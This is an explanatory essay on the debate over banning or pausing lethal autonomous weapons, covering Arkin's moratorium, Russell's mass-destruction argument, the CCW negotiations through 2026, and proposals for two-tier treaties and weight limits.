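Goose admitted that nobody could prove whether the technical problems could be solved, so he wanted states to apply the precautionary principle and act before the harm occurred. Arkin's moratorium is precautionary too, since it would keep the weapons off the battlefield while it lasted. The main difference is that his moratorium would lift once the evidence was good enough, while a treaty banning the weapons would remain in force until its members changed it.

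### The blinding-laser precedent

Goose's favourite precedent was the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, and Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* gives its history. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held expert meetings on the lasers between 1989 and 1991. It later warned governments that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale, for no more than the price of an ordinary rifle. Participants at the meetings estimated that advanced armies would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers. The United States opposed a ban at first but later accepted one. According to Human Rights Watch, nobody has since produced or used the weapons in armed conflict, not even countries outside the protocol.

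So states can ban a weapon just before it goes into production, even if a major power objects at first. But the comparison is limited, because a blinding laser is easy to define by what it does to its victim, and armies had other ways of disabling an enemy. Autonomy is a way of controlling many kinds of weapons, some of them in service for decades. Arkin did not discuss the lasers, but he quoted the argument in a Newsweek article that autonomous weapons differ from poison gas, landmines and cluster bombs because they could be more discriminating than human soldiers. If that is right, banning them would do humanitarian harm that the laser ban did not.

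### What governments have done

By December 2026 states had agreed on neither a ban nor a moratorium. According to Goose, no state at the CCW's April 2015 meeting said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and only the United States and Israel explicitly kept the option open. The Pentagon has since moved much further, though the version of Directive 3000.09 it reissued in January 2023 still includes a review by senior officials. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update and that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Arkin had made agreement on the term's meaning a condition for lifting the moratorium.

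The Pentagon did not wait for a moratorium. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The CCW's members responded to Heyns's 2013 report by convening experts, at the suggestion of Brazil and France. In 2016 they created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. These included the principles that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. Arkin had said much the same in 2013, but so had many others, and ban advocates could accept both principles. In 2024 the group began work on a "rolling text", a draft that delegates revise from session to session. The group's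 mandate ran until the end of 2026.

Many governments now favour a "two-tier" treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibited tier would typically include weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, had suggested a version of this in *Potential and Peril*, with regulation for sophisticated automatic weapons and a ban on those that can learn and change their sub-goals after deployment. The two-tier approach combines the campaign's demand for binding prohibitions with Arkin's preference for restrictions on use, and it resembles his 2017 suggestion of judging weapons one by one. But it doesn't include his moratorium, so a weapon in the regulated tier could go into service without anyone showing that it harms fewer civilians than soldiers do.

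The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and held informal consultations in New York in 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2024 for a treaty by 2026. Before the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, an Ireland-led group of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL. That position resembles Arkin's 2013 argument from existing law, but does not include the moratorium he called for.

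Løvold, who works for an organisation that favours a treaty, followed the drafting through the conference's last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still provided for an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", which would have left room for both tiers. Russia objected, and by half past three the phrase was gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date for the instrument states promised to "elaborate", and confirms that they did not commit to binding rules. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

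Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban could then write a treaty without the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would not bind either country. Its effect on them would depend on whether Goose was right that stigma restrains governments that never signed.

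## What did Stuart Russell reply, and did the two sides later find common ground?

Stuart Russell came to believe that both sides had spent too long arguing about whether robots could tell civilians from fighters. He worried more that one person could launch a million autonomous weapons if they were cheap, because they need no operators. Russell made this case to the CCW's expert meeting in Geneva in April 2015, three months before the open letter, and recounted it in 2022 in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

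### The Geneva talk

Russell explained autonomy with the example of chess. Programmers write a chess program but do not choose its moves, and it soon has to play from positions nobody has seen before. A weapon is autonomous in the same way if its choice of target depends on what its camera picks up after launch, which the operator could not have known.

This is close to the roboticist's sense of the word that Arkin used, but the two men disagreed about Phalanx. Arkin counted the ship-defence gun as lethal autonomy already in service. Russell set antimissile systems aside as autonomous but not lethal, since they shoot at missiles and not at people. That would answer the complaint that a ban comes too late. Russell's distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because a Communications of the ACM news article that quotes Arkin describes Phalanx as also defending against threatening aircraft, which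 may have crews.

Russell also told the diplomats that the weapons were much closer than campaigners thought. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace laureates were saying 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He said someone only had to combine existing technology, since small quadcopters were already on sale, the software in self-driving cars could track people in video, and remotely piloted drones carried guns and missiles.

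Russell thought a weapon would in some ways be easier to build than a self-driving car. A car must not make mistakes, but an army would be content with a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time, and could send three to be sure. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992). That figure covers only success against the intended target. Sending three weapons also creates three chances to hit somebody else, which was the kind of error Arkin cared about.

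### More accurate weapons, more deaths

Russell called the claim that autonomous weapons protect civilians "perhaps the most serious argument" in their favour. He was answering the American and British delegations, but Arkin makes the same claim. The claim depends on AI recognising lawful targets better than people do. In 2015 Russell thought this was probably impossible, but in 2022 he acknowledged that the technology had advanced.

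Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with machines, gave an example of the possible benefit in *Killer Robots and the Future of War* (2020), an episode of the podcast Brave New Planet. People take about half a second to act on what they see. If a child walks out of a building half a second before a guided weapon arrives, the person steering it cannot save the child, but a weapon with good enough sensors might turn away in time.

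Russell objected that this argument depends on armies using autonomous weapons much as they now use drones. If armies use them more often, or if other people use them for other purposes and in less clear-cut situations, more civilians could die even though each attack is more precise.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks that each kill 0.2 civilians on average:

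100 × 0.2 = 20 deaths

It then switches to autonomous weapons that halve the rate, but they are so cheap and safe for their owner that it carries out 300 attacks:

300 × 0.1 = 30 deaths

The weapon is twice as good by Arkin's measure, but ten more civilians are dead. At half the original rate, the army could double its attacks without increasing total civilian deaths. If it tripled its attacks, the rate would have to fall below about 0.067, a third of the original, for fewer civilians to die.

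To answer Russell, Arkin would have to show that autonomous weapons reduce the harm per attack by enough to outweigh any growth in the number of attacks by everyone who acquires them, or that some enforceable rule would limit that number. Comparing robots with soldiers on the same missions cannot show either, because it holds the number of missions fixed.

Arkin might have replied that some of the additional attacks would replace artillery or air strikes that kill more people, or would end a war sooner. In that case it would be fairer to compare whole wars, and the 300 attacks might be the better choice. Russell did not estimate how much use would grow. He said only that casualties "could be far greater", which shows the gap in the humanitarian argument but does not prove that the weapons would do more harm.

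### Weapons of mass destruction

Russell's main fear was of people who, unlike the army in this example, are not trying to spare civilians. He imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Since none needs a supervisor, the container's owner could send them all at once. Russell called the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

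A nuclear weapon destroys a city along with everything valuable in it, whereas a swarm of autonomous weapons could kill all the males between 12 and 60, or all the members of one religion, and leave the buildings standing. A war fought with such weapons could also grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear bomb.

Arkin thought a machine's ability to pick out the right person might save noncombatants. In Russell's scenario, the same ability makes the massacre more efficient. The ethical governor would not prevent it, because anyone planning a massacre would leave the governor out.

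Requiring a person to approve each target would at least slow such an attack. At one minute per target, approving a million targets would take about 16,700 hours. A large army could find a thousand people to do that in two long shifts, but a warlord probably could not, and any of the thousand might refuse. Arkin's proposed override would not have this effect, since his robots could keep attacking unless somebody stepped in.

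Russell himself called the shipping container speculative. The nearest real weapon he mentioned was Turkey's Kargu-2, which is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. He cited a 2021 UN report that said forces in Libya had used Kargus in 2020 to hunt down retreating fighters. This was far from a swarm of a million. However, Libya was under a complete UN arms embargo at the time, so it is some evidence that rules on who may have such weapons will not keep them out of a war.

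Defenders would also have some countermeasures. Ash Carter, a former US defense secretary, told Brave New Planet that he would jam or take over the radio link of a drone that threatened a stadium. An autonomous drone may have no link to jam, so he would try to fool its recognition software, for instance by changing the stadium's appearance. He admitted that an attacker could launch more drones than he could shoot down. It is also hard to see how disguise, which might protect one stadium for an afternoon, would protect a city.

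Russell chose the argument about mass destruction partly for tactical reasons. He doubted that morality or honour would sway governments that didn't trust each other to have either, so he hoped to appeal to their self-interest. He took biological weapons as his precedent. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these would become a cheap means of mass killing, and President Nixon gave them up in 1969 because he concluded that they would make the country less safe.

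The talk pleased the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors but annoyed the American and British delegations. Russell suspected that the two governments wanted to keep their military lead over any enemy who developed AI weapons. The biological weapons precedent is weak here because a germ is hard to aim and may infect the side that released it. Nixon therefore gave up less by renouncing biological weapons than a government would by renouncing autonomous submarines and aircraft.

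### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

The argument reached a wider public in the week of the open letter. Evan Ackerman argued in IEEE Spectrum that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, so people should work out how to make them ethical. He wanted people to ask whether such robots could do better in combat than armed humans, with "fewer casualties on both sides", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots*. Russell replied in Spectrum with Toby Walsh and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Arkin's article followed on 5 August.

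The three ban advocates continued to defend their proposal in October, when they wrote a joint response to Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer who had called it "unrealistic and dangerous" (Tegmark, 2015, *Wallace defends AI weapons*).

Arkin's article in IEEE Spectrum does not name Russell and does little to answer his argument. Arkin wrote that saying a thing cannot be built does not make it so, or we would have no supersonic aircraft, submarines or self-driving cars. That is a fair answer to people who thought the technology impossible, but Russell was alarmed because he thought it was about 18 months away.

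Arkin also didn't discuss what would happen if someone stole the robots, bought them on the black market or deliberately used them against civilians. He had claimed in 2013 to have good answers on proliferation, but he didn't give them in either of his 2015 articles.

Bjarte Østvold, a reader of Communications of the ACM in Oslo, noticed the same gap in Arkin's December article. He complained that it "tacitly assumed autonomous weapons will be used only by benevolent forces" and that the people deploying them could not corrupt the weapons' morals. He thought that both assumptions were false and that this was itself a strong argument for a ban.

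This argument goes too far as a general rule, because bad people also misuse rifles and few conclude that armies should have none. It is more persuasive when combined with Russell's point about scale, because autonomous weapons may let a cruel officer attack without soldiers who are willing to fire their rifles.

Østvold's second objection is harder to answer. He wrote that Arkin's reasons for autonomous robots apply equally to "autonomous safeguards on human-controlled weapons systems". With such safeguards, a person would choose the target and software could only block the shot. Arkin came close to describing such a system himself five years later. Explaining bounded morality on Brave New Planet, he said that if you mark schools, hospitals and mosques on a map and use GPS, "you can prevent someone from pulling a trigger", which implies a human is holding the weapon. Østvold also suggested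 that Arkin survey the people he wanted to protect, civilian victims of war crimes, on whether they wanted the robots.

### Searching for a compromise in 2019

In October 2019, Arkin and researchers who disagreed with him published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, a proposed policy roadmap. He later described the group as having "radically differing points of view".

The opening appeals to both sides. It warns that lethal autonomous weapons could "fundamentally alter humanity's relationship with violence in war", then adds that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to noncombatants. Arkin had been making the second point for a decade. But that sentence refers to AI rather than autonomous weapons, so someone who wanted AI only to advise human soldiers could also agree with it.

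The proposed moratorium had a time limit, whereas the one Arkin supported in 2015 would have run until people knew whether the weapons could spare civilians. When a fixed term ends, those who want to keep the suspension must persuade governments to renew it, even if nobody has learned anything about civilian deaths. But a government might be more willing to accept a pause that it knows will expire.

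Russell described a similar effort, in which Tegmark invited a small group to his house in Boston in late 2019. The group included AI researchers and people with military, diplomatic and arms-control backgrounds. Some members favoured autonomous weapons and others opposed them. Russell does not name Arkin or mention the joint article, so it is unclear from his account whether the meeting led to the article. If it did, the meeting must have taken place before the article came out in October.

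The group at Tegmark's house seemed to be getting nowhere until it began to consider a limited ban, which would require autonomous weapons to exceed a minimum weight and carry a minimum amount of explosive. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that burst inside the body. A modern version would ban swarms of tiny quadcopters but let the major powers keep developing autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft.

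Such a rule would address Russell's worst fear and probably not restrict Arkin's work, since a robot that clears rooms or guards a border would be much heavier than a tin of shoe polish. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell called it "better than nothing" but warned that it would in practice accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. He also expected manufacturers to press constantly for smaller weapons, and a black market to appear. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple.

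### Arkin's position after 2019

On 26 October 2020, The Boston Globe's website carried an article by Arkin and another arguing for a ban. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) wanted a moratorium until the weapons were "safe and effective", and said that if they could not reduce collateral damage, "then indeed it should be banned". He had held the same position in 2015 but stated it less plainly.

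Arkin had grown more confident about the technology. In 2015 he had written that robots "might be capable" of reducing civilian casualties, but now he was "convinced that they will eventually be able to perform more ethically than human soldiers", though not perfectly. His evidence was still the Army's 2006 survey, which is about soldiers and cannot show what a robot would do.

Arkin also wrote that armies want these weapons because robots let one soldier do the job of many, over larger areas and for longer, "with no sleep, no bathroom breaks". He presented this as a benefit, but it is also why Russell expected armies to use them more. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, cited the Gatling gun as a precedent on Brave New Planet. Richard Gatling invented the rapid-firing gun during the American Civil War, hoping that four men could do the work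 of a hundred and armies would need fewer soldiers, but its successors helped kill a generation of young men in the First World War.

Human Rights Watch's opposing article, *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans* (2020), raised a version of the benevolent-user objection. It argued that a robot, because it has no emotions, would be more likely than a soldier to carry out an unlawful order if someone programmed it to. Arkin designed his governor to refuse such orders, but a commander who controls the software can change what it refuses.

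Another of the article's arguments is weaker. Its author noted that none of the nine UN meetings held since 2014 had spent much time on whether better programming could solve the problem, and concluded that technical fixes were not an adequate response. But we can't tell whether Arkin was right from what diplomats thought worth discussing.

Scharre raised a different problem with judging robots by how well they obey the law. His sniper team was once hiding near the Afghan border when a girl of five or six came to look at them and, they later realised, reported their position by radio. Nobody on the team considered shooting her. Scharre believed the law would have allowed it, because she was scouting for the enemy, and that a robot programmed to follow the law perfectly "would have shot this little girl".

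That does not quite follow for Arkin's design. The law would have permitted the shot without requiring it, and his governor fires only if the rules of engagement also require an attack. But someone would have had to write those rules with such a child in mind. Arkin's claim that the laws of war already contain much of what compassion requires also seems weaker after this story, because the law did not require the soldiers' restraint.

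Arkin later discussed the weaponisation of AI in a radio interview. The World's *AI scientists are sounding the alarm over its weaponization* described him as a member of "the movement of concerned researchers", and the programme's summary mentions him alongside Russell and 300 researchers who had lobbied the German parliament for a ban. Arkin had been concerned about the weapons for years and could share the other researchers' worry while still preferring a moratorium, so the interview doesn't show that he had come to support a ban.

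Scharre, who also opposed a complete ban, thought governments should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The crew of a tank can climb out and run, he told Brave New Planet, but "you can't stop being a person". In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC asked for much the same prohibition, along with one on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). A ban on targeting people and the weight limit would both cover Russell's swarms, but only the ban would also cover a robot that Arkin had built to clear a room or counter a sniper, however carefully it chose when to shoot.
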